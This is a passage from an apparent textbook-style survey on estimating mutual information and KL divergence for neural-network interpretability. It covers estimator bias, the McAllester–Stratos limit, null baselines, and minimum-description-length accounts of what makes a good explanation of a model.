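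Mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). If X has a possible values and Y has b, their combination has up to ab, so the joint entropy is usually the most understated of the three. Because it has a minus sign, the mutual information comes out too high:

bias of I ≈ (a − 1)(b − 1)/(2N) nats

Suppose X and Y are independent and have 32 values each, so their mutual information is zero. With 10,000 samples, the plug-in estimate averages 31 × 31/20,000 = 0.048 nats, or about 0.07 bits. With 1,000 samples, about one for each of the 1,024 combinations, the estimate averages about 0.8 bits if all values are equally likely.

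The bias also makes features with more possible values look more informative. With 10,000 samples and a network that sorts inputs into ten classes, an irrelevant feature with two values appears to carry 0.0006 bits about the answer, and one with 100 values appears to carry 0.06 bits. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) gives the bias-corrected estimate, which subtracts the expected error for each pair of variables.

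The plug-in estimate of mutual information isn't always too high. Paninski points out that the two variables may occur in far fewer than ab combinations. If Y is an exact copy of X, there are only 32 combinations, and the plug-in estimate of their mutual information equals the plug-in estimate of X's entropy, which is slightly too low.

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the bias of all three quantities within one framework. For conditional entropy, subtracting the bias of H(X) from that of H(X,Y) gives −a(b − 1)/(2N) nats when every combination is possible, where X has a possible values, Y has b, and N is the number of samples. Conditional entropy measures what an explanation leaves unexplained, so calculating it from observed frequencies underestimates that remainder on average.

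These formulas describe the average error. Guaranteeing a bound on the error of a single estimate requires far more data. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a sample size sufficient for any distribution over a known, finite set of values. For two variables with 32 values each, its general formula gives about 94 million samples for an error below 0.1 bits with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and the paper also derives narrower intervals that depend on the observed frequencies.

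### When most values occur once or never

The Miller–Madow correction works only when there are many more samples than possible outcomes. The frequencies in N samples can't have an entropy above log₂ N, because the samples contain at most N different outcomes. For example, a source with 500 equally likely outcomes has 8.97 bits of entropy, but ten samples can't produce an uncorrected estimate above 3.32 bits, and the correction adds at most 0.65 bits.

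Paninski proves that if the number of possible outcomes grows in proportion to the number of samples, the bias persists no matter how many samples are collected. The estimates also vary little from one dataset to the next, so repeating the measurement will give nearly the same wrong answer, and the usual confidence interval will be much too narrow.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) describes an extreme case. For any input, each unit of a ReLU network is either on or off, so the pattern of active units can serve as a discrete label for the input. The number of possible patterns doubles with every unit, and even in networks of modest depth nearly every input in the sample can have its own pattern. Each pattern then occurs with only one class, so the plug-in estimate of the mutual information between pattern and class approaches the full entropy of the classes,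 whether the network is well trained or has learned nothing.

Standard bias corrections don't fix such estimates. The paper therefore reports two warning signs with each estimate: the number of different patterns divided by the number of samples, and the share of patterns that occur only once. It also merges patterns for which the network computes nearly the same linear function. This makes the estimate informative again in borderline cases, but it requires choosing how similar two functions must be for their patterns to be merged.

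More sophisticated estimators need less data, though not dramatically less. Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, determined the sample size that the best possible method needs when it has to work for every distribution over k outcomes. To estimate entropy to within ε, the required number of samples is on the order of

k/(ε log k) or (log k)²/ε², whichever is larger.

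For a distribution over k possible outcomes, the plug-in estimator of entropy needs on the order of k samples to be accurate at all, while the best methods need on the order of k/log k. With a million outcomes, log k is about 14, so the best methods need roughly a fourteenth as many samples, apart from constant factors. Entropy has no unbiased estimator, but a polynomial in the probabilities does if its degree is at most the number of samples. Wu and Yang therefore replace the entropy function with a polynomial that approximates it closely.

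That saving is of little use for the activations of a large network. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and we record only whether each activation is positive. There are 2^4096 possible patterns, and dividing by the logarithm of that number leaves about 2^4085 samples, far more than any experiment could collect. This figure is for the worst case, though. Real activations may occupy a tiny and fairly regular part of the space, but an estimate that relies on such regularity is only as reliable as that assumption.

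### The log N limit

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every method. Suppose a method takes N samples and returns a lower bound on the mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Then for N of 50 or more, with a probability of at least 96%, the bound it returns is no higher than

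2 ln N + 5 nats.

The most anyone can certify is 34 bits with 10,000 samples and 47 bits with a million, so a hundred times as much data adds only 13 bits.

To see why, suppose Y is an exact copy of X, so their mutual information equals the entropy of X, and 1,000 samples of X are all different. X may have a huge number of possible values, but a source with only 100 million equally likely values would also produce 1,000 different samples about 99.5% of the time, and its entropy is 26.6 bits. A method that certified 40 bits whenever all 1,000 samples were different would nearly always be wrong about the smaller source. The general proof replaces the rare outcomes of any distribution with a pool of equally likely ones, whose size is proportional to N². A sample of N draws will probably contain no repeats from the pool, so it can't reveal the replacement. The logarithm of N² gives the term 2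 ln N.

The theorem only restricts guarantees. An estimate of 200 bits may be right, but we can't prove it from the sample without an assumption about the distribution. The limit is irrelevant when the answer has few possible values. The digit network's answer carries at most 3.32 bits, and one token from a vocabulary of 50,277 carries at most 15.6. The limit matters for images, long texts and whole layers of activations.

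McAllester and Stratos prove a similar result for KL(P‖Q) when P is fully known but Q can only be sampled. No method can use N samples from Q to certify a divergence above ln N nats. This is because a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N, and from Q otherwise, has a divergence of at most ln N, and there is at least a one-in-four chance that N draws from it all come from Q. If an explanation consists only of sampled answers, such as a person's guesses, 1,000 guesses aren't enough to certify that it leaves more than about 10 bits unexplained. This limit doesn't apply if the explanation gives its probabilities.

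### Neural estimators

Researchers often estimate the mutual information between images or activations by training a neural network called a critic. The critic learns to give high scores to pairs of x and y that occurred together and low scores to pairs matched at random.

A contrastive estimator, such as CPC or InfoNCE, gives the critic n (x, y) pairs at a time. For each x, the critic assigns a probability to each of the n candidates for y. The estimate is log₂ n plus the average log-probability of the true y. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ n even if the critic is perfect. With batches of 128 pairs, the limit is 7 bits. Raising it to 20 bits would take batches of about a million pairs and a trillion comparisons per batch.

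Other estimators have no such ceiling, but their results can vary enormously. MINE, for example, trains a critic T to maximise

(average of T over true pairs) − ln(average of e^T over random pairs).

A few random pairs with extremely high scores can dominate the second average, and most batches contain none of them. Song and Ermon (2019) proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that even with a perfect critic, the variance of a related estimator called NWJ is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true mutual information in nats and n is the batch size. The same bound applies to MINE as n becomes large. For NWJ with batches of 128, the standard deviation is at least 4 bits when the true value is 10 bits, and at least 130 bits when the true value is 20 bits.

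McAllester and Stratos compared several estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, for which the true mutual information is known. They used batches of 128 and tuned every method's settings to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the truth, which no one could do with real data. Converted to bits, some of the results were:

| True value | CPC | MINE | Difference of entropies |
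|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 7.0 | 49.9 | 150.3 |

The last column shows their own method. It takes the average surprisal of a model that doesn't see the other variable and subtracts the average surprisal of one that does. V-information (the number of bits that an input saves the best predictors in a family V) is estimated the same way. The models in this column had the correct Gaussian form, but models of a slightly wrong form did equally well.

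Each of the two surprisals is an upper bound on an entropy, apart from sampling error, but their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. The log N limit does not apply to this method because the method does not guarantee a bound. McAllester and Stratos also used it to estimate 120 bits of mutual information between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. When they shuffled the pairs, the estimates fell to about −2 and −3 bits. The true value for shuffled pairs is zero, so these results give a rough idea of the error.

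An estimator can be tested even when the true value is unknown. Song and Ermon propose checking whether it gives zero for independent variables, whether processing the data ever raises its estimate, and whether its estimate doubles when given two independent copies of a pair. None of the estimators they examined passed all the tests on images.

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, note that traditional methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension. But if a few hidden variables account for all the dependence between X and Y, the number of samples needed depends on how many hidden variables there are. On artificial data with 500 observed dimensions, they obtained reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples.

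Their procedure repeats the estimate on subsets of different sizes. If the estimates follow a consistent trend, it extrapolates them to unlimited data and attaches a confidence interval; otherwise, it marks the estimate as unreliable. This check is useful for activations because nobody knows in advance whether a few hidden variables can describe a given layer. The procedure doesn't contradict McAllester and Stratos because it assumes there are few hidden variables, and their theorem excludes assumptions of that kind.

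### A guarantee for V-information

Restricting the observer to a family V also makes a guarantee possible. Let Î_V be the estimate a researcher gets by choosing the predictors in V that do best on N samples. Suppose that the logarithm of every probability (or probability density) these predictors assign lies between −B and B. Xu and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

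R is the Rademacher complexity of V, which measures how well the predictors' log-probabilities can match N random labels of +1 and −1. A flexible family can match even random labels quite well, so its success on a sample is weaker evidence that it will do well on new data. R typically shrinks as 1/√N. Statisticians call this kind of result a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound because the estimate is probably close to the true value.

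Xu and colleagues work out the bound for the linear bell-curve family that corresponds to R². If the lengths of the vectors x and y are at most k_x and k_y, and the weights of the linear function have a norm of at most 1, the error is at most

C/(2√N) × (1 + 4√(2 ln(1/δ))), where C = (k_x + k_y)² + ln 2π.

For vectors of length at most 1, C is 5.84. With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0292 × 10.79, or about 0.31 nats (0.45 bits), with 90% confidence. This is loose, because V-information can't exceed 0.5 nats in this setting. With a million samples, the bound falls to 0.03 nats, which is tight enough to be useful.

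The formula doesn't contain the number of dimensions, so a vector of length 1 with 4,096 coordinates needs no more samples than one with four. The number needed to estimate mutual information without assumptions, however, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The guarantee is possible because it covers only the predictors in V. A V-information of zero doesn't mean that the information is absent, as the example of the two switches showed, so a researcher has to report V along with the estimate.

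### When a researcher can query the target

A researcher can run a neural network on millions of inputs and usually read off the exact probability of every answer, whereas a neuroscientist may have to estimate a cell's response to an image from a few recordings. Access to the network removes most of the difficulty in measuring how well E predicts M. The researcher can calculate KL(M(·|x)‖E(·|x)) exactly for each sampled input x, so only the average over inputs is an estimate. That average has no plug-in bias as long as the researcher chose E before drawing the test inputs.

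Its accuracy is also easy to bound. Suppose E gives every possible answer a probability of at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million. No input can then contribute more than 20 bits to the average. The inequality that McAllester and Stratos use for cross-entropy applies here too, and bounds the error by

20 √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) bits.

For a million inputs and 95% confidence, the bound on the estimation error is 0.027 bits. If the researcher tests 1,000 explanations on the same inputs and picks the best, a bound that holds for all 1,000 explanations at once is only 0.046 bits.

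Some networks are available only through a service that returns answers without probabilities. We can still average E's surprisal over the answers, but to calculate the KL divergence we must also subtract M's entropy. Estimating that entropy from repeated queries reintroduces the plug-in bias. If an input has two equally likely answers and we sample ten times, the entropy estimate is on average about 0.07 bits too low, so E appears to leave about 0.07 bits more unexplained than it does.

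#### Rare inputs

Random sampling can miss rare inputs, even when queries take little compute. Suppose M does something unusual on one input in a million. A random sample of a million inputs has a 37% chance of containing no such input, and a 95% chance of finding at least one takes about three million. If only one particular sequence of ten tokens triggers this behavior, and the vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, there are about 10^47 sequences to try.

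Even when a sample includes the rare input, the average may barely change. If an explanation gives 20 bits of surprisal to a one-in-a-million behaviour, that behaviour adds only 20/1,000,000 = 0.00002 bits per input to the average. This is less than a thousandth of the 0.027-bit margin of error for a million inputs. Two explanations could therefore have indistinguishable scores even though one predicts the behaviour and the other practically rules it out. If an explanation gives the behaviour zero probability, its true average is infinite, but its score looks ordinary on any sample that doesn't include the behaviour.

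Jakulin argues in *Information-Theoretic Exploration and Evaluation of Models* that an expected loss is too optimistic a basis for many decisions, and suggests reporting the 99th-percentile loss as a practical worst case. That would reveal a failure on 2% of inputs, but not one on a millionth of them. To find rarer failures, a researcher has to change the input distribution D, either by searching for inputs on which M and E disagree or by writing the kinds of inputs that would matter most. The explanation then gets a separate score on each kind of input. This works only if someone thinks of the right kind of input or a search finds it.

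### Comparing with a null baseline

A precise estimate can still be poor evidence for the claim based on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional content. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

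The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because several of its methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They would then report the remaining error and its uncertainty, and compare the result with a null baseline, which is what the same method finds in a system that lacks the mechanism in question.

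For a trained network, one such baseline is the same architecture with random weights. The researcher applies the method to B random networks and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well)/(B + 1).

Twenty random networks are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048.

The paper applies this test to probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. Linear probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, did much better than guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. But at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. In a test on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

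This comparison tests whether training made sentiment and grammar easier to read from BERT's activations. Much of that information is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers, so these results don't show that the activations lack it. The sentiment probes also used only 1,000 sentences, and the trained model's advantage grew towards the later layers, so a larger experiment might detect a difference.

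A third experiment shows why the choice of baseline matters. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Probes on the word embeddings, which are the model's input vectors for each token, explained about 45% of the variance. When the researchers randomised the layers above the embeddings, probes on the last layer explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers scored clearly higher than the randomised ones. Most of the result comes from the embeddings, but if we compared the probes only with guessing, we would attribute nearly all of it to the layers.

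Random weights are only one possible null. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe is flexible enough to fit anything, and a partly trained network helps show when a property appeared. For cases where the data leave the reference model itself uncertain, Jakulin proposes measuring the divergence between two versions of that model that are both consistent with the data. As a rule of thumb, this divergence should be about a tenth of the divergence between the reference model and the alternative. Otherwise there isn't enough data to judge the alternative reliably.

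*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* disputes the objection that better methods would make such statistical tests unnecessary. It argues that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting probe size and adding random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

A high score on a random network can still be correct, because a random network also computes something, and a short rule may predict it well. Suppose a type of explanation accounts for 80% of the bits in a trained network and 75% in random networks of the same design. Anyone who only wants to predict the trained network can still rely on its explanation. But only the difference of five percentage points is evidence that the explanation describes a mechanism the network learned in training.

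## Why would the shortest description of a model be its best interpretation?

Accuracy alone can't identify a good explanation, because a list of every multiplication and addition a neural network performs on a given input is already a perfectly accurate one. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this the straightforward explanation and notes that it amounts to a proof that the network gives the output it does. But it isn't useful, because it is as long as the computation itself and has to be written again for every input. On the MDL view of interpretation, the best explanation is therefore the shortest one that is faithful enough.

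### A two-part code for explanations

To score explanations with a two-part code, let the target's behaviour take the place of the data and the explanation take the place of the hypothesis:

L(M) = L(E) + L(M | E)

L(E) is the complexity of the explanation E. L(M | E) is the number of bits needed to correct E until it matches the model M, so a low value means that E is faithful. An empty explanation takes no bits to state, so the corrections must specify all of M. The straightforward explanation needs no corrections but is very long.

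Ordinary model selection starts from a fixed sample whose source is unknown. Part of the sample is noise, and adding the two lengths keeps a statistician from fitting the hypothesis to that noise. In interpretability the source is M, which researchers know exactly and can run on as many inputs as they like, so the total depends on how many inputs they choose to count. The loop rule for the digit network takes 650 bits to state and saves 0.97 bits per picture. Over 100 pictures it saves 97 bits, so the total is longer with the rule than without it. Over 60,000 pictures it saves 58,000 bits. The rule starts to shorten the total at about 670 pictures, although neither the rule nor the network changes at that point.

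In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) keep the two terms separate instead of adding them, on the grounds that M has no noise to guard against. The user sets a limit on the error, such as 2.4 bits per picture, and looks for the shortest explanation within that limit. This is a problem in rate-distortion theory, which studies how few bits are needed for a copy whose error stays within a set limit. Keeping the terms separate also removes the arbitrary number of inputs from the comparison.

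The user still has to choose the limit, and the right choice depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, while guaranteeing its safety requires a more precise one.

We also have to choose what the explanation must match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the intermediate steps of E to match M's activations at each layer. Suppose one program multiplies by looking up answers in a table and another by repeated addition. "It multiplies" is a very short description that predicts every output of both programs, but it doesn't distinguish between them. Real cases are harder to settle. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two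 research groups that studied the same task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same network, both apparently valid.

"The shortest description of a model" could mean a description of its outputs, its weights, or the steps of its computation. Bushnaq and colleagues, who split a language model's weights into simple pieces, treat a short description of the weights as only a proxy for a short description of the computation.

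### Explanations as messages

One argument for the MDL view is that explaining is a form of communication. Ayonrinde (2025), in *Interpretability is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*, holds that a good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to the receiver and effectively communicated. Length matters because people can hold only a limited amount in mind. The length also depends on what the receiver already knows, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi write it as |E|_B, the number of bits needed to state an explanation E to someone who already knows the background theory B.

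Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, goes further and claims that understanding consists of compression. To understand something is to have a compact representation of it from which one can generate whatever else one needs. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire proof that a system of logic is sound. If the student had forgotten one step, the rest would have been lost. A logician remembers the strategy and the rules of the system, and can rebuild the proof from them. On this account, one person understands a subject better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description.

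Compression of this kind also helps predict new cases. Wilkenfeld discusses 22 data points scattered around a parabola. A tenth-degree polynomial fits the points more closely than the parabola because it bends to follow their random errors, which also makes it worse at predicting new points. Wilkenfeld accepts that for someone who cares only about those 22 points, the polynomial gives more understanding than the parabola with a list of corrections. Similarly, the shortest account of M's answers to a fixed list of inputs may be a poor account of its answers to other inputs.

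### Dennett's real patterns

The argument from communication concerns what is useful to people, whereas Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) uses description length to address whether a pattern is really there. His examples are pictures of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so that the rows together form five black squares, and some of the dots are then changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but one can instead describe the squares and list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern exists in the data if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

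Describing the squares saves fewer bits as more dots break the pattern. If nine dots are wrong, it takes about 80 bits to give their number and positions. If 225 are wrong, a quarter of the picture, it takes about 735. If half are wrong, it takes about 905, which is more than the 900 bits needed to list every dot, so describing the squares wastes bits. With 225 exceptions, whether describing the squares saves bits depends on the language. A code designed for pictures might describe them in a few dozen bits, which keeps the total well under 900. The English description "Ten black, then ten white, and so on" takes 288 bits at eight bits a character, which brings the total to more than 1,000.

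Dennett argues that a picture's name has to belong to a system that can describe every possible picture, so naming one picture "F" and sending that single letter would be cheating. There are 2^900 pictures of 900 dots, so the longest names in such a system need as many bits as the dot-by-dot list.

A second example in the same essay resembles the situation of someone studying a neural network. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off. This rule perfectly predicts the next step of any grid. Within the grid, one can build a computer that plays chess, though displaying it would take a screen kilometres across. Someone who applies the rule cell by cell has to update trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps to find out what happens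 next, while someone who recognises the chess program can ask what White's best move is. The chess description is far shorter, but its predictions can be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine. It also requires a scheme that says which clusters of cells stand for which moves, and the length of that scheme must be included in the total.

Dennett's test is too weak to establish the MDL view that the shortest description is the best interpretation. It counts any description shorter than the list as a real pattern, so a single set of data can contain many. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern that is wrong only 5% of the time. Both make money, and Dennett sees no need to declare one of them right. The preferable pattern depends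 on how dangerous errors are and how much effort one can spend on calculation. Likewise, an explanation allowed up to 25% errors and one allowed up to 5% can both be correct, and MDL ranks only explanations that meet the same limit.

His test also requires an exact copy of one picture. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that it is easier to reproduce the statistics of a source, because a random source can have a very short description, such as "toss a coin" for a series of coin tosses. Explaining a language model is closer to reproducing statistics, since the explanation only has to give the right probabilities.

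### Simplicity among other virtues

Philosophers of science have long listed simplicity among the marks of a good theory, but never as the only one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect such virtues from four traditions and give formulas for most of them. Several turn out to be part of the two-part code already. Accuracy is the probability that E gives to the observed data, so its logarithm is L(M | E) with the sign reversed. "Hard to vary", a virtue they take from the physicist David Deutsch, describes an explanation that no small edit can improve. They define it as a local maximum of

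log (accuracy of E) − (complexity of E).

If we measure complexity as length in bits, this is the two-part total with its sign reversed, so an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit shortens the total. The earlier explanation with a 30-bit clause for every exception fails this test, because deleting any one clause shortens the total.

Another of their virtues, co-explanation, is the ability to account for several observations together. Suppose that, according to E, M answers ten questions either all with yes or all with no, and each case is equally likely. Each yes then has a probability of 1/2 on its own, so ten yeses have ten bits of surprisal if we treat the answers separately. Together they also have a probability of 1/2, which is one bit, and the difference of nine bits is the co-explanation. A two-part code that encodes the answers jointly saves these nine bits, but it also has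 to describe how E links the answers. Including that description matters because conspiracy theories score very well on co-explanation by connecting many odd facts through hidden events, and only their complexity counts against them.

The total leaves out other virtues. One is fruitfulness, the probability that E gives to data nobody had when they devised E. Another is describing causes. A short formula that merely correlates with M's outputs can have a very small two-part length without describing anything that happens inside M.

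"Simple" can also mean different things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish parsimony (the number of things an explanation mentions), conciseness (its length in bits) and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that generates it). These measures can rank explanations differently. A single threshold and a table with a million entries each count as one thing, but the table takes far more bits to describe. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders usually count active features, which measures parsimony. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open question which measure of simplicity is right for interpretability.

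They also regard the virtues as signs that an explanation is true. Grünwald's defence of MDL doesn't rely on that claim, since he recommends short hypotheses as a strategy for learning from limited data. The disagreement matters less for neural networks than in most sciences. A researcher can test an explanation by running M on new inputs or changing one of its parts, so simplicity is less necessary as indirect evidence. The main remaining reasons to want a short explanation are that people have to use it and that nobody can test every input.

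### From a network's parts to its explanation

Gauderis and colleagues turn the MDL view into a definite procedure. They state it in category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things compose, but you can follow the main steps using only diagrams of boxes and wires.

They begin by describing a model with a diagram that shows its parts and how they connect, and a separate list that gives the function each part computes. For a model that names the animal in a picture and its colour, the diagram might contain a box for animals and a box for colours, and the list would contain the weights inside each box.

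An interpretation attaches words to the parts. Researchers can get these words from a part's place in the diagram or from what its function does, and Gauderis and colleagues require both methods to give the same words. Suppose a researcher labels a box "animal detector" because it feeds the animal output, but tests show that it responds to green backgrounds. The two methods give different words, so the label is wrong. Using only the diagram would leave the labels unchecked, and using only the model's overall behaviour would give the same explanation to two models that reach the same answers by different mechanisms.

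The explanation must also be detailed enough for someone to rebuild each part's function from its description, to within a chosen error. Agreement alone isn't enough, because "a mathematical function" is a correct label for every box. If the rebuilt parts are exact, so is the rebuilt model, but small errors in the parts can grow into a large error in the model. If ten parts work in sequence, each adds an error of 0.01, and each doubles any error it receives, the final error is about 10. A researcher therefore has to check the whole rebuilt model as well as its parts.

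#### An upper bound on length

The next step is to measure the length of the explanation. Its length in human terms depends on who receives it, so there is no obvious way to compute it. Gauderis and colleagues bound it from above with two quantities that are easier to discuss separately:

L(explanation) ≤ representation complexity + interpretation complexity

Representation complexity is the length of the diagram plus the lengths of all the functions in it, and it depends only on the model and the code for writing it down. Interpretation complexity is the length of the rule that translates those functions into words, and it depends on the person. In the proof, a sender transmits the diagram, the functions and the translation rule, and the receiver applies the rule to get the explanation. The shortest way to send the explanation therefore takes at most the sum of the two complexities, plus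 a few bits of instructions.

They calculate representation complexity for a small version of the animal-and-colour model, which has 64 input numbers and four outputs. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16. The simplest diagram is a single box that connects every input to every output. In the second diagram, 32 of the inputs pass through a bottleneck of four numbers. The animal box receives those four numbers, and the colour box receives them along with the other 32 inputs. The third diagram removes the wire from the bottleneck to the colour box, so the animal and colour boxes no longer share any inputs.

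| Version | Boxes and wires | Weights | Diagram (bits) | Functions (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 3 | 256 | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Shared bottleneck | 10 | 208 | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| Separate paths | 9 | 200 | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

All three versions have to compute the same function, at least to within the chosen error, so removing the wire is legitimate only if the colour output did not really depend on it. Gauderis and colleagues use the term "compressive refinement" for a change that shortens the representation while keeping the function.

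Splitting a model into smaller parts doesn't always shorten its description. If each of the 256 weights in the first version had its own box, the boxes and weights would take 256 × 24 = 6,144 bits, before counting any wires. Gauderis and colleagues argue that a manageable diagram usually exists, citing a theorem about compositional sparsity. According to the theorem, every function that a computer can calculate efficiently splits into parts that each depend on a few variables, and the number of parts grows polynomially rather than exponentially. But a polynomial number of parts can still be far more than anyone could read.

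#### The parsimony criterion

A shorter representation may be harder to put into words. The parsimony criterion states when the change is worthwhile:

bits saved in representation ≥ bits added in interpretation

Separating the two paths saves 80 bits. It also makes the colour box easier to describe, because we no longer have to explain why it reads numbers meant for animals, so the change meets the criterion. Suppose a different change also saved 80 bits but mixed the inputs so thoroughly that we needed 120 more bits of words to describe the new parts. The total would rise by 40 bits, so that change would fail the criterion.

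The criterion follows from the definitions by rearranging two sums, so its usefulness depends entirely on measuring interpretation complexity. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have made much less progress on this term than on the other. The criterion also compares upper bounds. The sentence "It recognises animals and colours by separate paths" takes 408 bits in English, compared with 1,744 in the table. For a large network, the gap between a useful sentence and a full description of the weights would be vast, so a refinement can lower the bound by millions of bits without changing the length of the shortest explanation.

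### Short is not the same as intelligible

The central objection to the MDL view is that compression often makes things harder to read. A zip file is shorter than the document it contains, but people can't read it without decompressing it. Programmers can shorten code by replacing every meaningful name with a single letter, and the code still runs, but it is much harder to understand and maintain.

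Dennett's pictures show that intelligibility also depends on format. If we cut one of the moderately noisy pictures into groups of four dots and write each group as one of sixteen symbols, the information is the same, but the squares vanish and the symbols look random to a human reader. Expertise matters too. Dennett cites experiments in which chess masters could recall a position from a real game after a glance but did much worse when the same pieces were placed at random, while beginners found both boards equally hard.

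A short description can also take too much work to use. The shortest program for M's behaviour might need a century to run, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Gauderis and colleagues concede that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which makes them a poor model of people. They suggest epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues proposed as a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract.

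Defenders of the view reply that they only ever meant some kinds of compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi restrict explanations to compressions that help people understand, and Wilkenfeld counts only compression that a person can actually use. This rules out the zip file, but usefulness may now be the only thing that makes a description a good interpretation, with length adding nothing. One commentator suggested to Wilkenfeld that understanding could just as well be defined as "useful knowledge". Wilkenfeld answers that understanding lets people handle new cases, and that it matters how much they can generate from how little. Someone who can derive only a single new result from a theory understands it less well than someone who can derive whole proofs. So length matters when comparing descriptions that people can use, but it doesn't determine which descriptions they can use.

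#### A code that favours what people find easy

Gauderis and colleagues propose building the restriction into the code by giving high probability, and therefore short codewords, to representations that people are likely to find easy, such as those with few connections, few dimensions or a clear hierarchy. The code is "comonotonic" with human difficulty if a representation with a shorter codeword never takes a person more bits to interpret. Under such a code, every compressive refinement satisfies the parsimony criterion, because it shortens the representation without lengthening the interpretation.

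For example, suppose representation A takes 1,800 bits in some neutral code and 500 bits to explain in words, while B takes 1,700 bits and 700 bits. Going from A to B shortens the representation by 100 bits but lengthens the total from 2,300 to 2,400. Because A has the smaller total, a comonotonic code has to give it a shorter codeword than B, so switching to B no longer counts as compression. By the Kraft inequality, shorter codewords for some representations leave less room for others, so strange and tangled representations get longer ones.

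This reply is circular as a proof that short explanations are intelligible, because it assumes a code in which shorter descriptions are easier to understand. To know that a code has this property, researchers must already know which representations people find easy, but representation complexity was attractive because they could compute it without asking people.

Gauderis and colleagues state that none of their formal results assume that networks are intelligible, and that the code only makes compressibility track interpretability. If a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, they argue, the search for a shorter representation will fail, which will reveal the problem. But a search can also fail because the method is weak or the code ranks representations wrongly, and no general procedure can show that a shorter description doesn't exist. For readers who don't share the optimism behind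 the code, they suggest a version that treats it as a hope. If the hope is mistaken, the code is merely inefficient, and a guarantee on its worst-case length still holds. That guarantee limits only the number of bits, so the explanation could still be unreadable.

The reply is more valuable as a research programme, because a proposed code makes predictions that experiments can check. Researchers could give readers pairs of decompositions of the same network, ask them to predict the network's answers to new inputs, and see whether they do better with the decomposition that has the shorter codeword. If they did so for many networks, it would be reasonable to trust the code on the next one. The argument would then rest on evidence about readers, which no theorem about description length can supply.

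The results would also depend on who the readers were and what they wanted to know. *Explanation for Whom?* gives the example of a developer and a regulator who study the same chart of which features influenced a decision and disagree about whether it explains anything. The paper argues that faithfulness and sparsity describe how an explanation relates to the model and reveal little about how it relates to the question someone asked. MDL can accommodate this by using a different code and error limit for each reader, but then no single shortest description is best for everyone.

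### Explanatory optimism

All of this assumes that intelligible descriptions exist. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) places this assumption at the core of mechanistic interpretability, and notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the assumption as a conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence in a certain class of explanatory complexity. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The principle assumes they have plenty of time, good explanations, and tools such as external memory.

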